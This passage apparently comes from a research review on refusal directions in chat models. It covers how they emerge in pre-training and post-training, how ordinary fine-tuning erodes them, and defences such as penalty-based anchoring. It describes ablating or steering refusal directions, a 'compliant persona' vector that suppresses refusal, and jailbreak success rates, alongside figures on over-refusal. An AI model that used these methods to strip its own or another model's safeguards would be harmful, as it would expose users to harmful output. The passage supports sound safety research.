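Suppose the chat model's direction points along the first axis, and the base model's averages are (3, 7) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 6), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with the first axis. But the gap along that axis is 2, so if prompts in each group vary by about 0.5 along it, the groups hardly overlap. The base model distinguishes harmful prompts mostly along the second axis, which might represent topic or tone.

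The experiments also differed in method. Arditi and colleagues gave the base models bare instructions, whereas Du and colleagues put the instructions in a simple user-and-assistant template and searched each model for its best layer and token. In Llama, the best layer was always 11, but the best template token was different for each model. That difference alone could lower the cosine.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.156 between a base model's refusal direction and the aligned model's, about twice the value for a matched control. Directions extracted from different halves of the 800 prompts agreed almost perfectly, so noisy estimates do not explain the low cosine. The paper concludes that the base model has a weak precursor and that post-training builds most of the refusal direction. At this cosine, the precursor accounts for about 2% of the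 aligned direction's squared length.

The base model's signal may also represent harm rather than refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction while the model still represented the request as harmful. There is no particular reason to expect a base model to prepare a refusal when it reads a bare instruction, so the signal Arditi and colleagues detected may mainly reflect recognition of harm. That would fit the earlier finding that base models can separate harmful from harmless prompts nearly as well as chat models.

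### Using the base model's direction in a chat model

Cosines do not show what a direction does, so Du and colleagues also tested the base model's direction in the post-trained models. One was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The other was a version of the same base model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, on a public dataset called Tulu 3. The table shows how often each model refused 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

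| | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning only | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, no intervention | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, own direction ablated | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, base direction ablated | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless prompts, no intervention | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, base direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |

In the Instruct model, the base direction has little effect either way. But adding it to the supervised model made that model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, more than the base model itself. Du and colleagues summarise their results as "limited forward transferability" and treat this figure as abnormal. The exception is substantial, because it means the later layers of the supervised model can turn the base model's direction into refusals.

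Adding the base direction can cause refusal even when ablating it doesn't prevent refusal. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the chat model's own difference is (10, 0). Ablating the base direction leaves 9 of those 10 units along the first axis, so the model would probably still refuse. Adding the base difference of (2, 6) to a harmless prompt moves it 2 units towards refusal, which could be enough if the model refuses easily. Du and colleagues suggest that the supervised model refuses more easily, and that the preference training behind the Instruct model reduced this tendency. But the Instruct model did not start from the supervised one, so differences in their data could also be responsible.

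The supervised model's results are also harder to interpret because it still refused 79% of harmful prompts after its own direction was ablated. A direction from another model could hardly be expected to reduce refusal further. But when Du and colleagues ablated the supervised model's direction in the Instruct model, refusal fell from 98% to 36%. The two separate rounds of post-training therefore produced partly interchangeable directions, perhaps because both started from the same base model.

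Results from two other families also vary. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablating the base direction cut the chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% from ablating its own direction. Adding the base direction worked less well, raising refusal of harmless prompts from 3% to 27%, compared with 68% for the chat model's own direction. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the base direction cut refusal of harmful prompts only from 98% to 87%. In both families, Du and colleagues took the base and chat directions from the same layer and token position, so a mismatch in position can't explain Gemma's result. They count both models as support for their conclusion, but the Qwen ablation is evidence against it.

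These experiments also contradict a statement in Arditi and colleagues' appendix that base models do not refuse harmful requests. Llama's base model refused about a fifth of them. A comment on *Base LLMs Refuse Too* reports that Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public text collection called the Pile, refused 13%. With a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, although some refusals were claims of incompetence. These counts are rough because researchers usually detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I don't", which can also appear in the nonsense that base models often write.

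Some recent base models may have learned refusal from conversations with chat models in their pre-training data. This could help explain why the base direction worked better in Qwen than in Gemma, but the developers have not disclosed enough about the data for others to check.

### When the refusal direction appears

The developers of OLMo, an open model family, have released checkpoints from several stages of post-training, so researchers can track refusal across the stages of a single model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) extracted a direction at each stage using 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, and ablating its direction changed almost nothing. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly every prompt, and its direction was already closely aligned with the final model's.

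Ablating the direction had a much larger effect after preference training than before it, even though the direction's length and orientation barely changed. The smaller effect before preference training resembles the result for the supervised Llama model, which kept refusing most harmful prompts after its own direction was ablated. One explanation is amplification in the broad sense, with later layers responding more strongly to the same signal. Another is that the supervised model can refuse in several ways, and preference training makes it rely more on one of them. Ablation alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

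The same paper found that training on refusals with varied opening phrases can spread refusal over more directions, which makes ablating one direction less effective. If every example begins with "I'm sorry", the model may need only one signal to produce that phrase.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning about safety, and a form of preference training called ORPO. Training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. No single method spread refusal over many components, preserved general ability and also left behaviour that small edits could correct. The first and last of these goals may conflict, because if small edits can correct a mechanism, they can also damage it.

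Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models, some of which had received preference training while others had learned refusal through fine-tuning alone. Despite this difference in training, ablating a single direction sharply reduced refusal in both groups.

### Old features that become active on harmful requests

If post-training reuses what the base model has, a dictionary trained only on the base model should contain the parts of the refusal direction. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (*Feature Drift*, 2026) trained such dictionaries, called sparse autoencoders, on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and applied them to the matching chat models. Reconstruction quality fell by about 7% to 9%. Most of this loss came from switching from web text to conversations, and only 2% to 3% came from switching to the chat model.

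Similar activations in the two models could explain this, so the researchers looked separately at tokens where the activations had a cosine below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. They calculated

explained ratio = squared reconstruction error on the chat activation / squared distance between the chat and base activations

The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The two models also activated different features on these tokens. Each dictionary allows 100 active features at a time, and the reported overlaps correspond to roughly 18 to 67 shared features.

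Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the features stay the same but training changes when and how strongly they are active. Training may also have added new directions, because the error was still 30% to 70% as large as the change between the models. Some of that error comes from ordinary imperfections in the dictionary, and the rest could be something the base model never represented.

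They then studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. For each of the dictionary's 65,536 features, they calculated how much stronger it was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once in the chat model and once in the base model. They took the 64 features with the largest differences in each and searched for the weighted sum that best matched the chat model's refusal direction:

| | Features chosen on the chat model | Features chosen on the base model |
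|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the chat model's refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful prompts after ablation | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusal of harmless prompts after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

Ablating the vector built from features chosen using the chat model worked about as well as ablating the refusal direction. Only 5 of the 64 features were on both lists. Galichin and colleagues infer that post-training makes a different set of existing features respond to harmful requests, and that these features control refusal.

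The way they chose the features favours this result. Apart from reconstruction error, the refusal direction is a weighted sum of the dictionary's feature vectors:

r(chat) ≈ Σⱼ (average strength on harmful prompts − average strength on harmless prompts) × dⱼ

The features they chose on the chat model have the largest differences in this sum. The features chosen on the base model are the largest terms in the base model's direction, and nobody expected them to match as well. The comparison therefore partly repeats Du and colleagues' finding that the two directions differ. A fairer test would also fit the features chosen on the base model to the base model's direction and check whether that controls the base model's refusals.

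However, chance does not explain the match, because the best combination of 64 random vectors in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.17 with any given direction. The features must therefore contain part of what the chat model uses to refuse. Because the dictionary came from the base model alone, this is good evidence that post-training reuses some directions the base model already had.

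The small overlap between the lists is weaker evidence for drift, because a feature can fall outside the base model's top 64 and still be active on harmful prompts. The researchers also read the chat model's activations at the end of its template and the base model's at a newline, so some features may differ because of the format. Adding the vector chosen using the chat model to the base model would be a more direct test.

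Much of the refusal direction seems unnecessary for refusing. Ablating a vector that has a cosine of 0.51 with the direction almost eliminated refusal, although the vector covers only about 26% of the direction's squared length and removing it leaves a difference 86% as long as before. The remaining difference may describe the harmful request without affecting whether the model refuses. Feature drift could also account for some of the refusal features that crosscoders classify as chat-only.

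### Several directions with one shared effect

Chat models refuse for many reasons besides harm. Joad and colleagues extracted 11 refusal directions from chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using requests that involved crime, hate speech, professional advice, missing information or abilities the model lacked. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

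All 11 steering directions had nearly the same effect on how often Gemma refused. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording. One made the model explain that it is not human, and another made it say briefly that it did not understand. However, at the strengths in the main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92% of all prompts, including harmless ones, which left little room for refusal rates to differ. Weaker steering gave a similar trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals, though refusal rose more gradually for some directions unrelated to safety.

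Ablation showed clearer differences between the directions. On a mixed set of requests that Gemma had refused, ablating any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14% of the refusals. Ablating a direction extracted from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81%, and 70% and 87% in the other two models. Joad and colleagues also report that ablating a safety direction removed most safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of the refusals about missing information or abilities. This is hard to reconcile with the low figures for single directions on the mixed set, so the mixed direction's success is more informative.

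Researchers using sparse autoencoders found some features that were active across many kinds of refusal and others that were specific to a topic or style. Different refusal directions may therefore be different mixtures of these shared and specialised features. When researchers average over many harmful prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did, the shared features dominate and refusal looks like a single direction.

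### How a persona can suppress refusal

The character a model is playing can also affect whether a refusal signal leads to a refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a "compliant persona" direction from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by comparing two sets of system prompts, one telling the model to be compliant and the other telling it the opposite. Adding this direction at layer 20 cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Of the new answers, 56% were incoherent or only partly responsive, and 42% bypassed the refusal. In Qwen, refusals fell from 69% to 32%.

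To find where this happens, Zhong and Li added the refusal direction back at different layers. In Llama, adding it at layer 14 raised the refusal rate to only 2.6%, compared with 42.8% at layer 22 and 65.5% at layers 22 and 24 together. They conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal but the persona stops later layers from expressing it, which would mean the persona overrides the signal.

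They also removed the persona direction at layer 20, which restored refusals to 96.8%, but this only deletes what they had just added at the same layer. Removing it at layer 22 is more informative because two layers had already processed the altered activations. This still restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there had no effect.

Zhong and Li rule out direct cancellation because the persona and refusal directions have a cosine of only −0.18 in Llama, but this evidence is less decisive than it appears. They added the persona direction at three times a reference length, which moved activations about 0.54 reference lengths away from refusal. This could cancel a good part of the refusal signal, depending on its size. If so, restoring the refusal direction at layer 22 might work because it replaces what the steering removed. The failure at layer 14 is also ambiguous,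 since the answers neither refused nor contained much harmful information.

The experiment shows that a chat model can stop refusing because of a signal that researchers would miss if they measured only the refusal direction. It does not show that refusal depends on the chat model's default assistant persona, because the compliant persona is distinct from it. The directions for the two personas had a cosine of about 0.1 in both models. The experiment also involved no training. Post-training may build refusal partly by making a cautious character the default, and the "toxic persona" feature described earlier shows that fine-tuning can strengthen other characters.

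### What pre-training leaves for refusal training to use

In large models, it is difficult to compare refusal training with the circuits that existed beforehand. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, used two-layer transformers and two simple tasks. The model saw four examples of a short string followed by its first or last token, then had to continue the pattern with a new string.

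The researchers trained some models on an even mix of both tasks throughout pre-training. They trained others on data that started with 90% of one task and gradually moved to an even mix. All 100 models with the uneven start learned both tasks well, compared with 22 of the 100 trained on an even mix throughout. The researchers used only those 22 in the comparisons that follow.

The training order changed the circuits. In models trained on an even mix, both tasks relied on the attention step in the second layer, and disabling it lowered accuracy to 52% and 43%. In models that started on an uneven mix, disabling that step lowered accuracy on copying the first token to 2% but left accuracy on copying the last token at 99%. Copying the last token relied mainly on the feed-forward network instead.

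Bruijns and colleagues then trained the models to output a special refusal token for one task while still performing the other. Models with separate circuits for the two tasks learned this with few mistakes, but models with a shared circuit also refused the other task early in refusal training. Activation patching showed that, in both groups, refusal relied on the components that had mattered most before refusal training, so the training had reused existing circuits.

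This is the most direct evidence in this section that refusal training builds on existing circuits, but refusing a copying task does not require recognising harm. A language model also has many more components that could support a new mechanism. Still, the result suggests one cause of over-refusal. A chat model may refuse a question about killing a computer process because it handles the question partly through the same circuits as questions about killing people.

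Differences in pre-training can also affect how durable refusal is. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two language models, only one of which had a final stretch of pre-training focused on safety. After supervised fine-tuning, both models were trained with reinforcement learning to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They reached similar accuracy, 59.4% and 58.7%, but refusal fell by 16.9 percentage points in the model without the safety-focused stretch and by 6.1 points in the other.

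## How later fine-tuning moves the refusal direction

Under claim (b), later fine-tuning weakens a chat model's refusal direction. If so, repeated measurements should show the direction changing, and preventing the change should preserve refusal. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found that the direction changes and that holding it in place helps preserve refusal. But training on examples of refusals can turn the direction just as far while making a model refuse harmful requests far more often.

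### The direction turns early in training

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked when the refusal direction changes during fine-tuning. They used LoRA to train the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B for ten epochs on harmless data, which combined 6,659 worked solutions to reasoning problems with 10,000 everyday instructions and answers. At several checkpoints, they extracted a new refusal direction at every layer and calculated its cosine similarity with the original one.

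The refusal direction turned in all three models, most during the first pass through the data and only a little over the last five. Du, Fan and colleagues suggest that the early updates are larger because the model's errors on the new data are still large. In the two Llama models the direction turned further in deeper layers, while in Qwen it turned most in the middle layers.

Over the same training, the models became much less likely to refuse harmful requests. The researchers tested each model on two collections of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate rose from 6% to 61% in Llama 2, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2. They counted any reply without a recognised harmless phrase as a successful attack, so some of these replies may not have been harmful.

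### A penalty on movement along the direction

Two things that happen during the same training need not be cause and effect. To test for a causal link, Du, Fan and colleagues added a penalty, which they call ProCon, for moving activations along the original refusal direction:

total loss = task loss + α × Σ |r̂ · x(now) − r̂ · x(before training)|

The sum runs over every layer and every token of the training answers. The training data is harmless, so the penalty affects harmful requests only indirectly. It works if keeping the projections of harmless text steady also keeps those of harmful requests steady.

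They tried a light penalty throughout training (α of 0.1 or 0.2) and a strong one (1 or 2) at the start only. The strong penalty lasted about four passes in the Llama models and sixteen in Qwen, and the usual ten passes without a penalty followed. The table shows the average ASR:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
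| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty first, then none | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong penalty first, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning in every case. Keeping the strong penalty throughout lowered the ASR further but reduced the gain in reasoning.

The early penalty's success is more surprising, because those models then went through the same ten passes that had ruined refusal in the others. It also kept the final direction closer to the original, so the first few updates seem to matter a lot. Applying the light penalty only at the last layer worked less well (48.3% in Llama 2, compared with 28.8% for all layers), which suggests that the change builds up across the layers.

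Other results suggest that the penalty is not uniquely effective. Safety examples alone brought Llama 2 down to 35.3%, so the last row of the table combines two treatments. Another method, SWAT, shifts more of the early learning to the parts of the network that matter least for safety. It reached 31.4% on Llama 3 without safety examples, which is better than the penalty's 37.9%. SWAT does not use the refusal direction, though it may still limit drift as a side effect.

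### Three changes in a refusal subspace

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri allow for more than one refusal direction. Their defence, RefusalGuard, starts from a small set of refusal directions in the original model, and they propose three ways fine-tuning could damage this structure. They measured all three in Llama 3.1 8B during training on ten harmful examples, as the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%.

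Harmful prompts might activate the original refusal directions less after fine-tuning. The projection of their activations onto the refusal subspace shrank to 68% of its original length, and the cosine between the activations and that projection fell from 0.91 to 0.63.

The geometry might also change. The drift between the old and new subspaces, which is zero when they coincide, rose to 0.31. Activity within the original subspace became less even, as the largest of its four coordinates grew from 31% to 53% of the total. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri argue that this makes refusal brittle. But their figures for evenness are not fully consistent. They report an entropy of 1.25 after training, although four shares whose largest averages 53% can't have an average entropy above about 1.21.

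Finally, learning the task might push directly on the refusal directions. They estimated how one training step would move the activation on a harmful prompt, then calculated

interference = length of the movement inside the refusal subspace / length of the whole movement

The interference rose from 0.12 to 0.46, so the share of the movement's squared length inside the subspace rose from about 1% to 21%. Even the starting value was well above chance, since a random movement in this model's 4,096 dimensions would have an interference of about 0.03 with a four-dimensional subspace.

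RefusalGuard leaves the model's weights frozen and trains small edits to its activations. It adds a penalty, with strength λ, on the squared length of the part of each edit that lies inside the refusal subspace. Edits in all other directions are free. Varying λ gives the clearest evidence:

| λ | Subspace drift | ASR | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 27% | 77.9% |
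| 0.05 | 0.15 | 17% | 77.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 7% | 74.9% |

These rows differ only in the strength of the penalty. The ASR falls steadily as the drift decreases, and most of that fall comes before the task score drops by one point.

The same defence also worked when the fine-tuning data was harmless. After ordinary LoRA training on mathematics, medical questions or general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 33% to 40% on three sets of harmful requests. With RefusalGuard, the ASR was 3.5% to 5.5%, and task accuracy was about two points lower. Gemma 2 2B benefited similarly, but its mathematics accuracy was nearly four points lower. These comparisons isolate the effect of the penalty less well than those in the table, because RefusalGuard also differs from LoRA in how it trains the model.

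Both defences leave two gaps in the evidence about cause and effect. Neither study tried the same penalty on random directions, which would show how much of the benefit comes from restraining the model in general. The studies also didn't measure over-refusal, so some of the apparent safety could come from refusing harmless requests.

The penalties also do not target rotation specifically. In the two-dimensional example, where the harmful average starts at (4, 1) and the harmless one at (1, 1), both penalties discourage any change to the first coordinate. They would therefore discourage attenuation, a shift and the rotation described earlier, all of which lower that coordinate for harmful prompts. But they would not prevent the harmful average from moving to (4, 5). The difference between the averages would then be (3, 4), which has a cosine of only 0.6 with the old direction even though the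 component along that direction is unchanged. So if such a penalty preserves refusal, something other than rotation may have caused the damage.

### Three harmless tasks in a row

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado let the refusal direction move freely and compared training methods that increase or decrease refusal. They fine-tuned the chat models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks, one after another: completing code, summarising news in German and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they tried all six orders.

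Every task order left the model giving more harmful answers than it did at the start. The average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. Training on science questions first raised Llama's rate to only 10.4%, but the runs that ended with them averaged 47.7%. Later training sometimes reduced the ASR, and in one order Mistral's fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the final task, code. Training on a single task also raised the ASR. Three batches of code alone increased it by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama.

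To see what would prevent this, they mixed the same 500 safety prompts into each task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious. The prompts could affect training in two ways:

loss = task loss + β × error on the supplied replies + α × squared difference from the original model's word scores

With β = 1 and α = 0, the model learns to give the supplied replies, which refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. With β = 0 and α = 1, it learns to keep the original model's scores for every possible next word. The researchers also tried combining the two. In the table, over-refusal is the share of 500 suspicious-looking but harmless prompts that the model refused. The results after fine-tuning are averages over three of the orders, so the ASRs differ slightly from those above.

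| Model and training | Cosine with original direction | Length | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 1 | 2.89 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 2.08 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, supplied replies | 0.718 | 2.44 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, output matching | 0.976 | 2.92 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, both | 0.960 | 2.85 | 7.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 1 | 2.77 | 5.8% | 72.4% |
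| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 2.43 | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama, supplied replies | 0.827 | 2.51 | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama, output matching | 0.995 | 2.79 | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Llama, both | 0.992 | 2.76 | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The rows for task-only training fit claim (b). The direction became 28% shorter and turned by about 42 degrees in Mistral, and became 12% shorter and turned by about 27 degrees in Llama. The gap along the original direction (length times the cosine of the angle turned) fell by nearly half in Mistral, from 2.89 to about 1.53, and by about a fifth in Llama, from 2.77 to 2.17.

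Sampling error is unlikely to explain the change in direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the same prompts, layer and token throughout, and they measured a cosine of 0.98 or more after output matching. Without that evidence, the cosine of 0.74 could be noise in some layers, because Nguyen and colleagues found that directions estimated from resampled prompts usually had a cosine above 0.9, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in some layers of Qwen3 8B.

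Even so, the size of the change does not predict the loss of safety. Llama's direction moved less than Mistral's, yet its attack success rate rose by more. Llama also stopped refusing most of the harmless prompts it used to refuse, so some of the refusals that training removed were unwanted.

### Training on refusals turns the direction too

Training with the supplied replies lowered Mistral's ASR to 1.0%, even though it turned the refusal direction slightly further than the tasks alone did and left it shorter than in the original model. These changes therefore don't reliably mean less refusal. Output matching kept the direction almost exactly where it was, and the ASR stayed near its starting point, at 46.7%.

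The lengths and cosines show that training with the supplied replies changed the component along the old direction, rather than only adding a new component as in the move to (4, 5). In Llama, the gap along the old direction was about 2.08 after training with the supplied replies, slightly less than the 2.17 after training on the tasks alone. The ASR was 1.2% with the supplied replies and 38.3% with the tasks alone.

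A stable refusal direction is also an unreliable guide to how often a model refuses. Mistral refused far more often after the combined method than after output matching, with attack success rates of 7.1% and 46.7%, even though its refusal direction had nearly the same length and orientation in both cases. The cause could be a shift or a change in later layers, which these measurements would miss.

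The low ASRs came with more refusals of harmless prompts. On a second set of such prompts, training on the supplied replies raised over-refusal from 4.8% to 28.0% in Mistral and to 24.9% in Llama. Adding output matching reduced these figures to 17.3% and 10.5%. In two of the Mistral runs, a more even mix of harmful and harmless safety prompts lowered over-refusal on the main set by 11 to 15 points but raised the ASR by 1 to 6. Safe LoRA, a different defence applied after training, had a similar trade-off in Llama, lowering the ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% but raising over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting did not lower the ASR in Mistral.

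None of this appeared in the task scores. The similarity between Mistral's code and the reference answers rose from 9.8 points to between 53 and 54 under all four training methods, and Llama's scores rose by about as much. The models trained with safety prompts also forgot slightly less of their earlier tasks. A developer who checked only the task scores would have found the four models nearly equivalent, even though one refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests.

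The main pattern held across three random seeds in one task order. In a smaller test on Gemma 2 9B, training on the tasks alone raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%. Training on the supplied replies lowered it to 1.2%, and output matching left it at 2.1%.

### Refusals that do not depend on the measured direction

To find the source of the extra refusals when the measured direction had become shorter, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ablated each model's current direction. This removed 69% of refusals in the original Llama, 65% after training on the tasks alone, and 71% after output matching. After training on the supplied replies, it removed only 6%, and the figure had already fallen to 3% by the end of the first task.

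After fine-tuning on the harmless tasks, Llama refused less often, and most of its refusals still relied on the extracted direction. Fine-tuning on the supplied replies made it refuse much more often, with almost no refusals depending on that direction. The pattern was milder in Gemma, where ablating the direction removed 15% of refusals after the supplied replies and 59% after output matching. Mistral is less informative because ablation removed only 42% of its refusals even before fine-tuning.

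The refusal direction still separated the harmful and harmless prompts used to extract it, but it was no longer closely related to refusal. The model may now represent refusal at another layer or token position.

Refusal may also have spread over several directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training can cause this in Llama 3 8B and two Gemma 2 models. Researchers collected refusal directions from different stages of training and tested them in the finished models. In each model, seven or eight of these directions remained more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Four to six of those, each added on its own, made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless prompts.

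The wording of the supplied refusals could contribute. The OLMo experiments in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* showed that varied opening phrases can make refusal harder to ablate. The supplied refusals came from a public dataset rather than from Llama's own replies, so they may have taught it new ways to begin a refusal.

The extraction method may also cancel out the signal that triggers refusal. Suppose training moves the harmful average from (4, 1) to (4, 4) and the harmless average from (1, 1) to (1, 4), and later layers learn to trigger refusal when the second coordinate is high. The difference between the averages is still (3, 0), so the measured direction does not change, and ablating it leaves the new signal intact. Such a model would also refuse harmless prompts, which would fit the rise in over-refusal, though Llama still answered about three quarters of the kind of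 harmless prompts used in the extraction. To find such a signal, researchers would have to compare refused prompts with answered ones, whatever their topic. Reporting the two averages separately would not be enough, because the signal lies outside the measured direction.

### When the best layer and token move

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let the layer and token vary as they searched for the best refusal direction in Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and five versions that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The best direction was at a different layer or token in every fine-tuned model than in its base model. For the medical Gemma, it moved from layer 31 to layer 21, which could mean that refusal now happens earlier in the model or only that two candidates had nearly equal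 scores.

At layer 13, the newly chosen layer, harmful and harmless prompts were closer together relative to their spread in the medical Llama than in the original model. This was true along the old direction, the new one and a third that came from separate prompts. On harmful prompts, layer 13 itself added about a quarter less along the old and new directions than it had before fine-tuning.

They then tested whether layer 13 itself had changed or was receiving different inputs. With the same inputs, the layer's old and new weights gave almost the same result, so nearly all of the attenuation came from earlier layers. This is some of the best evidence for attenuation after ordinary fine-tuning because it accounts for the spread and locates the source, although it comes from a single model.

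The old direction was also the better one for repairing the fine-tuned model. Chhabra and colleagues strengthened whatever layer 13 wrote along a chosen direction r̂ by changing its weights:

W(repaired) = W + α r̂ r̂ᵀ W

An attack that adds an optimised string of characters to each request succeeded 31% of the time. Strengthening the old direction lowered this rate to 4%, while strengthening the new one lowered it only to 25%. The new direction came from a token four places before the end of the prompt. At the final token, where the model generates the first word of its response, strengthening it did much less to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. After fine-tuning, the search therefore does not always select the direction that best controls refusal.

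### Why the penalties work even though the direction can move safely

The penalties and output matching both keep a model close to its starting point, so whether they are safe depends on how safe the model was to begin with. Most models in the two penalty studies started with a low attack success rate (ASR), so staying close to the original looked safe. Mistral started at 52.1%, and output matching preserved most of its harmful answers along with its refusal direction.

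Training on harmless tasks and training on refusal examples can both shrink a model's old refusal signal, but only refusal examples also train the model to refuse by other means. Harmless tasks contain nothing that would rebuild a refusal signal, so if training on them shrinks the old one, refusals fall. A penalty that prevents the shrinking prevents some of the fall. After training on refusal examples, the old direction can move without reducing refusals.

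The length and angle of a refusal direction can show that training has changed how a model separates two sets of prompts, and how early the change began, but not whether the model has become safer or less safe. Mistral's direction turned by about 45 degrees both when its attack success rate rose to 70% and when it fell to 1%.

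## Whether lost refusal has been erased or overridden

A model that stops refusing after fine-tuning may have lost what it needs to refuse, or it may still have most of it while something else determines the output. Measuring how far the refusal direction has turned or shrunk doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers have tried to read the old signals from fine-tuned models, copy them back in, and measure how little training restores refusal. Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

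### The idea of a wrapper

The idea that fine-tuning hides abilities instead of deleting them predates the work on refusal directions. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested it on small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. One model learned mostly to count the letter *a* in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings with exactly one more *b* than *a*, so it could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding 1.

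The model no longer reported the count of *a*, but a linear probe could still read that count from its activations. After the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, the model went back to counting *a* and got worse at counting *b*. They call the added step a wrapper because the old computation continues and a small, local change transforms its result. The effect was clearest at a low learning rate. At a higher one, the probe's accuracy dropped in some models.

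The same paper has a control that most later studies lack. Small language models learned to write children's stories, some of them with a plot twist, and fine-tuning then taught them to leave twists out. The researchers trained them to write twists again, alongside a model that had seen no twists in pre-training. Two of the fine-tuned models started at the same level as that control, which makes them the fairest comparison:

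| Share of stories with a twist after | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model that had known twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Second model that had known twists | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Model that had never seen twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Earlier knowledge gave a lead of 13 to 25 percentage points after 30 steps, but the control had also improved by then and eventually caught up.

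The wrapper idea could explain lost refusal in two ways. Post-training may have wrapped harmful abilities in refusal, and later fine-tuning may strip that wrapper off, which would erase refusal and expose abilities that were there all along. Or later fine-tuning may add a second wrapper that turns a refusal signal into an answer, which would override refusal. Jain and colleagues warned of the first possibility, that ordinary fine-tuning could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper.

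### What 100 harmless examples change

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on Alpaca, the public set of ordinary instructions that Qi and colleagues had used. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%. The columns show both before training, after 100 examples and after 5,000:

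| Model and training | ASR before | ASR, 100 | ASR, 5,000 | MMLU before | MMLU, 100 | MMLU, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

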